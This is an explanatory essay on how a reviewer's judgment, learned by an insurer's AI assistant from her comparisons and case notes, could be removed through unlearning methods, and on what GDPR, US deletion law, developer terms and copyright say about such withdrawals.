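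The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Each stage trains on all the slices added so far. If training on one slice takes one unit of work, 50 stages take 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units, and the last stage alone takes 50. Removing an example from the last slice requires repeating only that stage, which is 25.5 times faster than retraining the shard's model from the beginning. Removing an example from the first slice requires repeating every stage, so the saved weights don't reduce the work. If the withdrawn example is equally likely to be in any slice, they reduce the expected work by only about a third.

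With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal means retraining about a twentieth of the system. If $k$ withdrawals fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right]$$

Twenty withdrawals affect about 13 of the 20 shards, and 60 affect about 19. This is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at roughly three withdrawals per shard.

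Mara's withdrawal counts as 3,000 of these. If the company had scattered her comparisons at random, each of the twenty shards would contain about 150 of them, and it would have to retrain every model. It should therefore give each of its twenty reviewers a separate shard. When Mara withdraws, it can then delete the model trained on her shard and keep using the other nineteen without retraining them.

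But each model would then learn from only one person's cases. According to *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA tends to be notably inaccurate when the shards hold different kinds of data. Mara's model would also have only one vote in twenty, so if she alone notices that a file is suspicious, the other models would outvote hers. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes, which would give more weight to a model that is confident but outnumbered.

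The tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each, which requires storing up to 1,000 sets of weights. On two simple classification tasks, removal was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. When each model started from one already trained on other data, accuracy fell by only about two points. An insurer would start from a general-purpose model, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide.

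SISA suits a reward model quite well, because the company can average twenty scores, but it doesn't suit the assistant. Reinforcement learning would train the assistant on the averaged scores, so it would depend on all twenty shards, and the company would still have to retrain it and the smaller model after each withdrawal. SISA also wouldn't change Mara's stored notes, her skill file or the new rule in the handbook.

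### Detachable modules

Another approach keeps each data owner's contribution in a removable part of one model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built such a system from a *mixture of experts*, a model with several parallel blocks, called experts, in each layer. A small component called the router sets how much each expert contributes to the processing of each word. Leaving out some details, the output of a layer is

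$$y = \sum_i p_i(x)\,M_i(x), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{r_j \cdot x}}$$

where $x$ represents the current word in its context, $M_i$ is expert $i$, and $r_i$ is a list of numbers that determines which inputs go to that expert. To opt out, an owner has the developer delete one $M_i$ and its $r_i$. If three active experts had shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, deleting the last leaves the others with 62.5 and 37.5 percent.

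This removes the data's influence because only the owner's expert and its $r_i$ learn from that data. Each owner starts from the same public model, adds one expert, and trains it and its $r_i$ while the rest of the model stays frozen. The exception is an optional last step in which the developer adjusts all the $r_i$ together, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. After an opt-out, a strict developer would repeat this step, which takes fairly little compute.

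In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 47.8 across a range of tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation as the combined model. It scored 51.5 with the same amount of data, which took about twice the computation. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a model with eight experts, the model got worse at writing news, but its other abilities barely changed.

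That is encouraging, but news is a large and distinct subject. Each expert had more than four billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Mara's 200 notes are far too few to train one. A small adapter for each reviewer would be more realistic, and Shi and colleagues mention earlier work that used adapters for opt-outs. The company would also have to find every copy of the deleted part. When Shi and colleagues tried to extract training documents from the math data, they recovered 0.7 percent from a FlexOlmo model that included the math expert and 1.6 percent from a separate model trained on that data, compared with 0.1 percent from a model not trained on it.

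Learned judgment poses a more serious difficulty. FlexOlmo's experts learned during pretraining, when a model mostly acquires knowledge, whereas Mara taught the assistant how to behave. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to this later training and found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked. An expert trained to use software tools scored 20.3 with those layers frozen, hardly better than 19.6 without that training. It scored 46.4 when the layers that represent and produce words could also change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the rest of the shared layers could change too.

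Morrison and colleagues therefore let each expert change the shared layers, then average the resulting versions of those layers. If Mara had trained one of these experts, deleting it would leave her contribution to the averaged layers in place. The company could still remove her contribution completely if it had kept each version of the shared layers. It would average the remaining versions and retrain the router, which needed only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

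Morrison and colleagues tested adding and replacing experts but not removing them. Replacing an old coding expert with a better one raised the coding score by 16.5 points and changed no other category by more than two points, so the parts seem largely independent. But a behavior can have several sources. Adding the safety expert raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. Removing it would presumably return the score to about 75, still well above the original model's 51.3, because the general training data mixed into the other experts had already taught much of the same behavior.

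A company can't easily add such partitions later. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge from an existing model into experts that a developer could then delete. After the deletion, but before a further cleanup step, one model still scored 64.3 percent on a test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score 25 percent. The method stops new data from entering the original experts, but they already hold some of the knowledge.

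### Keeping the material outside the weights

Instead of training on Mara's notes, the company could store them in a searchable database. When a claim comes in, software finds the most similar notes and adds them to the assistant's prompt. Once the company deletes her notes, they can't affect the next decision, and no retraining is necessary. The company can also log the notes retrieved for each claim, which gives a much clearer record of her influence than any estimate from a trained model's weights.

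Searching for and reading extra text takes additional computation for every claim, and the company has to delete the search index and cached copies along with the notes. The database also holds less of Mara's judgment than training might capture. A good model may infer from ten similar cases how she weighs evidence, but it has to do so again for each claim, using only the cases the search finds. If the company later trains a model on letters the assistant wrote with her notes in view, her judgment enters the weights anyway.

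Skill files are also stored outside the weights, but they hold rules instead of the original material. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, a system from May 2026, is the most developed attempt to make such files easy to control. Its original purpose was to preserve what a team loses when a colleague leaves. Each package it produces has a capability track, which holds working methods, standards and rules of thumb, and a behavior track, which holds how the person communicates and deals with others. An agent can load either track alone, so a company could use Mara's methods without imitating her manner.

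The package also contains data about its sources, how the system generated it, its version and how many corrections it has received. A user who thinks the file is wrong can type something like "she would push back here." If the correction is about behavior, the system records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and if it is about work, the system rewrites the relevant section. Either way, it archives the old version before producing a new one, and the user can restore any archived version or delete the package.

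*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* calls such packages "governable," and they are more governable than weights. Anyone can open Mara's file, find the sentence about unusually complete paperwork, and remove it. The agent then stops receiving that instruction, though it may still follow the same rule if it learned the rule elsewhere.

However, the user is the one who can do this, and in the workplace version the user is normally a coworker or the employer. Mara may have left the company before anyone created the file. Her colleagues can even correct the file's account of what she would do, and *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* acknowledges that corrections can introduce the editor's bias. The paper lists deletion among the system's features but leaves consent and complete redaction to a separate review.

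Deleting the current file isn't enough either. Every correction leaves an archived version, and until a user clears these out, anyone with access can restore a rule that Mara asked to have removed. The source material is stored in a separate folder. Users can also install the package in several agent programs or publish it in a public gallery, which listed 215 skills in late May 2026. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* recommends a takedown process for the gallery but describes no way to recall installed copies. A company could avoid part of this problem by having its agents fetch the file from a single server every time they need it and letting Mara switch it off there herself.

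It is also unclear how much judgment such a file contains. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* does not claim that its packages reproduce a person faithfully or improve anyone's work. Its example of an engineer's distilled expertise is a set of checks for reviewing software, such as whether the code verifies users' identities, validates their input and protects sensitive data. A competent reviewer would find most of these in a handbook. If Polanyi is right, this engineer stood out by knowing when a small oddity mattered, which is the knowledge least likely to end up in a file. A skill file may therefore be easy to withdraw partly because it never held what was most distinctive about the person.

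### Limiting everyone's effect in advance

Differential privacy limits each person's effect on the model by adding noise during training, rather than by keeping Mara's contribution separate. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that the protection has to apply to people and not to single records, because one person usually contributes many records. A guarantee that covers only one comparison gives little protection to someone who made 3,000.

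*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this to preference labels. Its guarantee uses the same inequality as certified unlearning, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the same roles, but it compares the models that could result from one person's actual labels with those that could result from different labels by that person. It also holds from the start, whether or not anyone withdraws. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, changing all of Mara's labels can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. If different labels from her would give a 10 percent chance of a model that approves a certain claim, her actual labels give a chance between 3.7 and 27.2 percent. The privacy blogger Ted explains the bound in terms of betting. Someone who starts with even odds between two guesses about Mara's labels can be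 at most about 73 percent sure of either after studying the model.

Even under this fairly strict bound, one person's data could move the probability of an outcome from 50 percent to anywhere between 18 and 82 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because it makes a person's influence small but not zero. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero would remove the influence, but then the model couldn't learn from anyone.

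It is also a poor way to learn from an expert. The simplest method flips some labels at random. To protect all 3,000 of Mara's comparisons together at $\varepsilon = 1$, the company would have to keep each true label with a probability of only 50.008 percent. On average, the resulting set would contain only 0.25 more correct labels than if the company had chosen every label by tossing a coin.

Zhang and colleagues' method is much more efficient. At each training step, it computes the average change from each person's labels, leaves out people whose averages differ too much from most of the others, and adds noise to the combined result. Leaving those people out keeps the noise small, but it means the method may discard Mara's work if she reads claims differently from all her colleagues.

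In a test on summaries, Zhang and colleagues treated the data as coming from 1,800 people with 50 labels each. At $\varepsilon = 3$, every private method produced a model that lost more than half of its comparisons with the model before preference training. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the model trained with their method won 63 percent, but that setting allows one person's labels to make an outcome nearly 3,000 times as likely. The insurer has only twenty reviewers, so it would need much more noise to hide any one of them. Differential privacy makes more sense when a company wants to know what thousands of customers have in common. This version also protects only labels, so Mara's case notes would need separate protection.

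Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, suggest a compromise that makes full use of the data while people consent. The developer first trains a model on a protected version of the data, which it can produce by adding noise or by shuffling identifying details among similar records. It then fine-tunes that model on the original data. After a withdrawal, it returns to the protected model and fine-tunes again on the originals that remain. The company would benefit from Mara's real judgment until she left, but the protected version of her work would still influence the model afterward. This would satisfy a patient worried about exposure better than it would satisfy Mara, who objects to the company's continued use of her skill.

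### What separation costs

Judgment is easiest to remove when a developer has kept it apart from everything else the model learned, but it is often useful because it is mixed with the rest. Mara's wariness of tidy paperwork is more useful if the assistant learns it from burst pipes and also applies it to car accidents. In the Bridgewater experiment, training worked better than written instructions, which the firm could have deleted at any time. FlexOlmo scored nearly four points below a model trained on the same data together. The modular system that Morrison and colleagues built came close to full retraining overall, at 49.1 against 50.5, but fell almost ten points behind on coding.

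Separation doesn't always reduce generalization, though. A module still works with the shared model beneath it, so an adapter trained on Mara's property claims could use what that model has learned about cars. Shi and colleagues found that combining experts improved results even on some tests where no single expert had outperformed the public model. Keeping training separate can also protect what a model has learned. In Morrison and colleagues' system, training on mathematics and code couldn't overwrite the safety expert, and the combined model scored 94.0 on safety, compared with 90.4 for a fully retrained model.

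The loss in performance also depends on how the model is divided. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) considered predefined subject areas too restrictive, so in *EMO* they let groups of experts form during training, requiring only that all the words in a document draw on the same pool of experts. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, their model lost about one percentage point on it, while a standard model lost ten. But the groups that formed correspond to topics such as mathematics or code, not to individual contributors, as a withdrawal would require. In such a model, Mara's notes on floods would probably share experts with her colleagues' notes on floods, so the company couldn't remove what the model learned from hers without also removing what it learned from theirs.

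These experiments also separate whole subjects. Separating the contributions of twenty people who do the same job could reduce performance more, because each part would have to learn the job from a twentieth of the data. An insurer could limit this loss by sorting its data by permission. It could train shared weights on data from reviewers who promise not to withdraw for five years. Mara wants to stay free to withdraw, so her data would train only an adapter on top of those weights, and the insurer would delete the adapter if she withdrew. The insurer would then lose only what she had added to her colleagues' shared skill, provided it had never used the combined system's answers to train anything else.

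## What do data protection law and developers' terms require?

Most companies won't keep each reviewer's work separate unless they have to, so what happens to Mara's contribution may depend on what the law requires of her employer. Suppose the insurer is in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over their *personal data*, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of what Mara wrote is about other people's burst pipes, and she can use those rights only for material that counts as information about her.

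### Is a judgment its author's personal data?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar question in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him, but the institute withheld his exam script. The Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that Nowak's answers met all three tests. The answers showed what he knew and sometimes his "thought processes, and judgment," the institute collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his career.

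The examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, because they assessed him. The Court added that they were information about the examiner too, since the same information can relate to several people. Mara is in the examiner's position, so her note on a claim may relate both to the claimant and to her. But the examiner wasn't asking for anything, so the Court didn't have to decide what rights an assessor has over an assessment.

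The CJEU went further in 2025, in a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular failed, the Board asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. A lower court had ruled that the supervisor should have examined the comments' content, purpose or effect before treating them as personal data. The CJEU disagreed because, as its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) explains, personal opinions are "an expression of a person's thinking" and therefore necessarily closely linked to that person.

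An earlier ruling, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), seems to point the other way. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which a case officer explained the decision. The Court held that the applicants' names, religion and similar details were personal data, but that the officer's legal analysis, in itself, was not. It was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The Court also reasoned that people have access to their data so that they can check it and correct mistakes, and an applicant can't correct a legal analysis the way they can correct a date of birth.

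Mara's case notes resemble that analysis, because they apply a policy to a claimant's facts. But the Court considered only whether the analysis was the applicant's personal data, and the later rulings suggest that it could have been the officer's. Mara decides claims on the insurer's behalf, whereas the bank's shareholders were speaking for themselves. The insurer might rely on that difference, but the examiner in *Nowak* was also working for an institution, and the comments still related to the examiner. So Mara's comparisons and notes are probably her personal data, as long as someone can connect them to her.

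Preference data often doesn't name the judge, so that condition matters. In *Rethinking Personal Data*, Burton, a privacy lawyer, explains that the Single Resolution Board gave each comment a code and sent Deloitte 1,104 comments without the means to link the codes to names. The Court accepted that a comment could be personal data for the Board, which had those means, but not for Deloitte. According to the judgment, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces, this is possible only if the recipient can't undo the coding or identify the author in other ways, such as by cross-checking.

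If the insurer keeps a list of who made which comparison, Mara's comparisons are personal data when the insurer holds them. An outside firm that trains the reward model and knows her only as "reviewer 14" may hold no personal data about her, and on Burton's reading it would then have no duty to answer her request for erasure. The firm would find it harder to argue that her case notes aren't personal data, because anyone who knows the twenty reviewers might recognize her style.

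This gives companies an incentive to destroy such lists. The list allows the insurer to find and remove Mara's comparisons, but it also keeps them subject to the law. If the insurer destroyed the list, it could no longer honor her withdrawal, but it might also escape the duty to do so.

### What the GDPR requires after a withdrawal

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of six. Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Under the same article, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, which matches the moral conclusion about Mara's original training. But once she withdraws, the insurer can no longer use her records for anything that depended on her consent.

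Article 17(1)(b) also requires a company to erase the data if the person withdraws the consent on which its use was based and the company has no other legal ground for that use. Mara made the comparisons only to train AI, so the insurer has no obvious reason to keep them. It still needs her case notes to explain past decisions and to defend them if a claimant sues, so it can leave the notes in the claim files. But it must remove them from the training set and from any database that the assistant searches.

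That reason for keeping the notes eventually stops applying. In *Nowak*, the Court thought a candidate might be able to demand the destruction of an exam script once nobody could challenge the result any longer. When the insurer erases data, it must also tell anyone to whom it gave that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It should therefore tell a team that received a copy of Mara's comparisons that she has withdrawn.

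A company can't wait until someone withdraws consent to find another legal ground for using their data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has said that a company may not ask for consent while intending to switch to another ground if the person withdraws. If it could, withdrawing consent would have no effect. Nicosia, a data protection consultant, discusses this problem in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*.

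The GDPR also gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but a change of mind doesn't make a record inaccurate. Nowak couldn't correct his wrong answers, because they accurately showed what he knew on the day of the exam. If Mara now thinks she was too hard on late claimants, she can ask the insurer to erase her old comparisons but not to revise them, because they are still accurate records of what she preferred at the time.

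### When the employer is the one asking

Consent is valid only if a person gives it freely. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent call employees' consent to their employer problematic in most cases, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The guidelines allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences, such as when a film crew wants to record in part of an office and staff who don't want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. Mara was free to refuse, but her employer would have to prove that. Evidence that other reviewers had refused and kept their pay and prospects would help.

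If the insurer can't prove this, it never had valid consent, and the training was unlawful unless some other legal basis covered it. Mara would then be in a stronger position than if she had agreed freely and changed her mind. She could demand erasure because the company had used her data unlawfully, and a regulator could order it without waiting for her request, as Velli (2024) notes.

Employers therefore have a reason to avoid consent and rely on their *legitimate interests* instead. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes a three-step test. First, the company must have a real, lawful and clearly stated interest. Second, it must need the data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. Third, the person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest. An insurer that wants to settle claims faster should pass the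 first step. At the second, it would have to explain why 57,000 comparisons from willing reviewers aren't enough. The third depends partly on what Mara could reasonably expect, given her relationship with the company and what it told her.

If the insurer passes this test, Mara has no consent to withdraw. She can still object under Article 21 of the GDPR, on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. Nicosia argues that this basis is sometimes more honest, because it "does not promise something the controller cannot deliver" (the *controller* is whoever decides why and how to use the data). But Mara would lose the right to leave without giving a reason. Someone who simply dislikes what the company does with her skill may find it hard to show that her objection relates to her own situation. The company could make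 up for this by offering everyone an unconditional opt-out from the start, which is one of the safeguards the EDPB suggests.

Some scholars of employment law think individual rights can't offset an employer's power, and want employees to have collective rights over data as well. Mara's case is a further argument for collective rights, because when reviewers make the same judgments, withdrawing consent may have an effect only if they do it together.

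### Does the model contain Mara's data?

Whether the GDPR also covers the assistant depends on what its weights contain. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous once training is over. The Board answered that it does not always, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though the weights contain no record that anyone could look up. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data or obtain it through queries. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

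In one of the Board's examples, which is close to learned judgment, a developer fine-tunes a model on recordings of one person so that it can mimic their voice. The model isn't anonymous, because its purpose is to provide information about that person. The same reasoning seems to apply to a "digital Mara" that the insurer trained only on her work so that junior reviewers could ask it what she would do.

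The shared assistant, by contrast, learned from twenty people, and nobody can ask it what Mara in particular would decide. It may question claims that have tidy paperwork because of her, but someone who noticed this habit couldn't tell where it came from. Unless the assistant can reproduce her notes, a regulator could well conclude that it contains no personal data about her.

The GDPR is therefore more likely to apply to systems built to make removal easy. An adapter that contains only Mara's contribution and has her name on it is simple to delete, but it is also the kind of component most likely to count as her personal data. Mixing her work with everyone else's makes her contribution much harder to remove and may take the model outside the GDPR altogether.

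The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model if its developer used personal data unlawfully. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original violation makes the present use unlawful.
- If a different company runs such a model, regulators should consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had obtained the data.
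- If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier violation doesn't affect its use.

Regulators can choose the remedy, but it must be proportionate. They might fine the developer or order it to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure isn't possible, they might order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion creates no general duty to retrain a model whenever someone withdraws consent.

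Mara's withdrawal doesn't fit any of these situations, because her employer trained the assistant lawfully. But if an anonymous model can stay in use after unlawful training, it can surely stay in use after lawful training, so her employer could keep running an anonymous assistant without her consent. If the assistant contains her personal data, running it may count as using that data, and her consent no longer provides a legal basis. Her employer would then have to remove the data or stop using the assistant, unless another legal basis already applied.

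Under the GDPR, it therefore matters whether someone could learn something about Mara from the model, while the moral question is whether her contribution still changes what the assistant does. The law would let the insurer keep an assistant that decided hundreds of claims differently because of Mara, as long as it revealed nothing about her.

Kolpakov argues in *The AI right to unlearn* that the deeper purpose of the right to erasure is self-determination, a person's authority to decide when their past stops defining them. A test based only on what a model reveals does little to protect that authority.

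### Is it enough to leave her out next time?

Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, argues in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that a company should delete the person's data everywhere it is stored and exclude that person from all future training, fine-tuning and feedback loops, but need not retrain existing models. Kota's main reason is that a company can guarantee exclusion and let an auditor check it, whereas unlearning isn't yet reliable enough.

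Kota's position applies only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model isn't memorizing or leaking data. If any condition fails, the company should again consider a planned refresh of the model. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this position.

Kota's argument that a single person's influence is "already diluted across billions of parameters" is weaker, because an influence can be spread over billions of weights and still be large. It should be judged by how much the model's behavior depends on that person. Kota argues more convincingly that retraining would do little for the person's privacy, though privacy isn't Mara's main complaint.

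Exclusion could still give Mara most of what she wants, though later than she asked, because companies replace their models often. If the insurer trains its next assistant without her records, that assistant will be what it would have been had she never contributed. This works only if the insurer also leaves out the old assistant's answers, which might otherwise enter the new training data through the feedback loops that Kota mentions.

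Nicosia is more concerned with what the company knew when it asked for consent. In one example, an employee lets her employer use her photograph in its marketing and later withdraws her consent. The employer removes the photograph from its online channels within 24 hours, but it has already distributed thousands of printed brochures abroad, and it knew when it ordered them that it wouldn't be able to get them back. Nicosia argues that because the GDPR makes easy withdrawal part of valid consent, the consent may be questionable if the company knew from the start that withdrawing would have little effect. No EDPB guidance or regulator's decision directly settles the point.

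The brochures are a good analogy for model weights that the insurer has published, because it can't recall the copies. The analogy is weaker for the assistant, which the insurer runs itself and could switch off immediately. Honoring Mara's withdrawal would be expensive, but the company couldn't say that it had no control over the result.

Suppose, though, that the insurer had always planned to keep the assistant whatever Mara decided, and had told her only that she could withdraw at any time. If Nicosia is right, her consent might have been invalid from the start. The training would then have lacked consent as a legal basis, and Kota's first condition might fail too. Whether a company can defend leaving existing models alone therefore depends on what it told people before training.

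Nicosia recommends telling people plainly, before they sign, what withdrawal can't undo. Mara's form could have said that the company would delete her comparisons within a month and leave them out of every later model, but would keep the current assistant until it was replaced, within a year at most. Nicosia warns that this disclosure doesn't make irreversible processing reversible. The notice would still have given Mara a real choice and a date by which her contribution would be gone. If the assistant contained her personal data, however, she would have the right to withdraw regardless of the notice.

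### What regulators have dealt with so far

Recent disputes have mostly concerned the collection and use of data, and have done little to settle what happens to a model already trained on that data. The Decoder's *X in the crosshairs of data protection advocates over AI training* describes one from 2024. X, formerly Twitter, agreed in court to temporarily stop using data it had collected from EU users before they could withdraw their consent to AI training. The privacy group noyb complained that the Irish regulator was mainly limiting the damage and hadn't questioned whether the training was legal.

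A newer case involves people who do Mara's kind of work. On October 27, 2026, noyb announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI's platform, Outlier, has more than 900,000 freelancers who write prompts and rank answers for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. According to noyb, the platform tracks these workers invasively and makes them pass biometric identity checks to earn money. The complaints also allege that some requests for data went unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

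Scale AI rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by November 3, when Popular AI published *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). The dispute about consent is familiar from employment, where it's hard to call an agreement free if a worker can't get paid without it. But noyb's objections to tracking and identity checks concern the information the platform collects about its workers. If noyb wins on those points, the platform will have to monitor workers less closely, but the rankings they have already supplied can still shape its customers' models.

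### Deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California gives people a right to ask businesses to delete their personal information. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad's *Forget Me Not?* treats this as a counterpart to the European right. In California, employees as well as customers have the right, and they don't have to show that they ever gave or withdrew consent.

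California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, with exceptions that include some for internal uses the person would expect. Mara could probably ask a Californian insurer to delete her comparisons, but the insurer might argue that it inferred her skill file rather than collecting it from her. Since 2025, California law has also recognized that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. This is close to the European test, and an assistant that can't output anything about Mara would probably not be covered.

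The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, required the company to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept those photos after promising to delete them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

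Such an order is meant to take away what a company gained by breaking the law. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, among other violations, so it needs to find that the company did something wrong. Mara's employer obtained her comparisons fairly, and her change of mind doesn't mean it did anything wrong. Hutson and colleagues argue that remedies should match the seriousness of the harm or violation, with targeted unlearning in some cases and the loss of the whole model in others. A company that trained a model with valid consent, and responds properly when someone withdraws it, hasn't committed a violation for such a remedy to correct.

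The Everalbum case shows how a withdrawal can lead to a violation. Part of Everalbum's fault was that it broke its promise to people who left. If the insurer had told its reviewers that they could take everything back, and then kept using what it had learned from them, it would have broken a similar promise. Mara is an employee, not a customer, so she might have to sue for breach of contract instead of relying on the FTC.

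### What developers promise

AI developers tend to promise less than that. When Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 for permission to train on their chats, it told them that if they changed their minds, it would leave their chats out of future training. But the chats might remain in training that had already started and in models already trained. OpenAI's opt-out at that time applied to new conversations. Google told users of its Gemini app that if its human reviewers had examined a conversation, it could keep that conversation for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity, because it had disconnected the conversation from the user's account.

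These promises cover collection and stored records, and none commits the developer to changing a finished model. They are close to Kota's position, although Google's users couldn't even count on Google to delete every record. Google's reason also resembles the problem with the insurer's list of reviewers, because disconnecting a conversation from its author protects the author's privacy but also prevents the author from getting it back.

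Such terms wouldn't help Mara much anyway, because they govern a developer's relationship with its account holders, and the account holder is the insurer. Large developers generally don't train their own models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. The insurer decided to train on Mara's work, so she needs a promise from the insurer.

The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed computer code, shows that the effect of an opt-out depends on whether people use it before training. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the collection in 2022 for others to train models on. Programmers can check whether it includes their code and ask BigCode to leave it out of the next version. Before training its StarCoder model in 2023, BigCode removed the code of everyone whose request it had processed, so the model learned nothing from those copies.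 People who asked later could have their code removed from later versions of the collection, but this didn't change StarCoder.

Anyone who downloads The Stack also agrees to update to the latest usable version. This extends an opt-out to copies that BigCode doesn't control, if the people holding them cooperate. An insurer could adopt both ideas by showing reviewers their comparisons a month before training begins and requiring everyone who receives the dataset to make later deletions. The waiting period would most help reviewers who have doubts early. It would have helped Mara less, because she couldn't see how the assistant treated claimants until the company had trained it.

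## Is a model a derivative work of what it learned from?

Under the GDPR, much depends on whether a model reveals something about Mara. Copyright might suit her better, because it gives authors some control over what others make from their work. Suppose her insurer is in the United States. Under section 106(2) of the US Copyright Act, only a copyright owner may prepare a *derivative work* or let someone else prepare one. Section 101 defines this as a work based on one or more existing works, such as a translation, film version, abridgment, or "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted."

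The assistant is based on Mara's work in the everyday sense, but the legal sense is narrower. The congressional committee that reported on the Act in 1976 explained that a derivative work infringes only if it incorporates some portion of the original. A piece of music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe, even if the composer could not have written it without reading the novel.

Section 102(b) also excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation from copyright, however an author describes them. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping method and included ruled forms for it. Baker sold account books with similar forms, and the Court held that copyright in Selden's book gave no exclusive right to the method. The Court gave the example of a physician, who doesn't gain the sole right to make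 and sell a new medicine by publishing a book about it.

### Mara's notes and Mara's method

A colleague who copies Mara's sentence about what a water stain can and cannot prove into a training manual needs the copyright owner's permission, because the sentence is expression. A colleague who starts double-checking claims with tidy paperwork, as she does, needs no permission, because that is a method. Her skill file resembles an abridgment if it condenses her notes and keeps much of their wording, but if it restates her rules in fresh words, it uses only what section 102(b) leaves unprotected.

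A recent ruling suggests that Mara's notes would easily qualify for protection. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, employs editors to write *headnotes*, short statements of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, used thousands of them to train a rival search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, even though the editors generally follow the court's own language and try to stay under 800 characters. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), this was because the editors had to choose which issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put the point concisely. Mara makes more of these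 choices, since nobody has written up the claim before her.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If that criticism is right, Mara's shortest notes might lose protection too, because there are not many ways to write that the pipe burst outside the building.

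Her comparisons are in a much weaker position. Each one records a choice between two letters she didn't write, so she could express only one of two things. Her best precedent is *CCC Information Services v. Maclean Hunter* (1994), in which a federal appeals court protected a guide's estimates of used-car prices because the editors had reached them through professional judgment. Mara could argue that her 3,000 choices, taken together, also reflect professional judgment and could have come out in a vast number of ways. But the same is true of a candidate's answers to a long multiple-choice test, and the company selected the pairs she compared.

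Her comparisons taught the assistant the most because they reveal the pattern in her decisions, but they contain hardly any expression, so copyright protects them the least.

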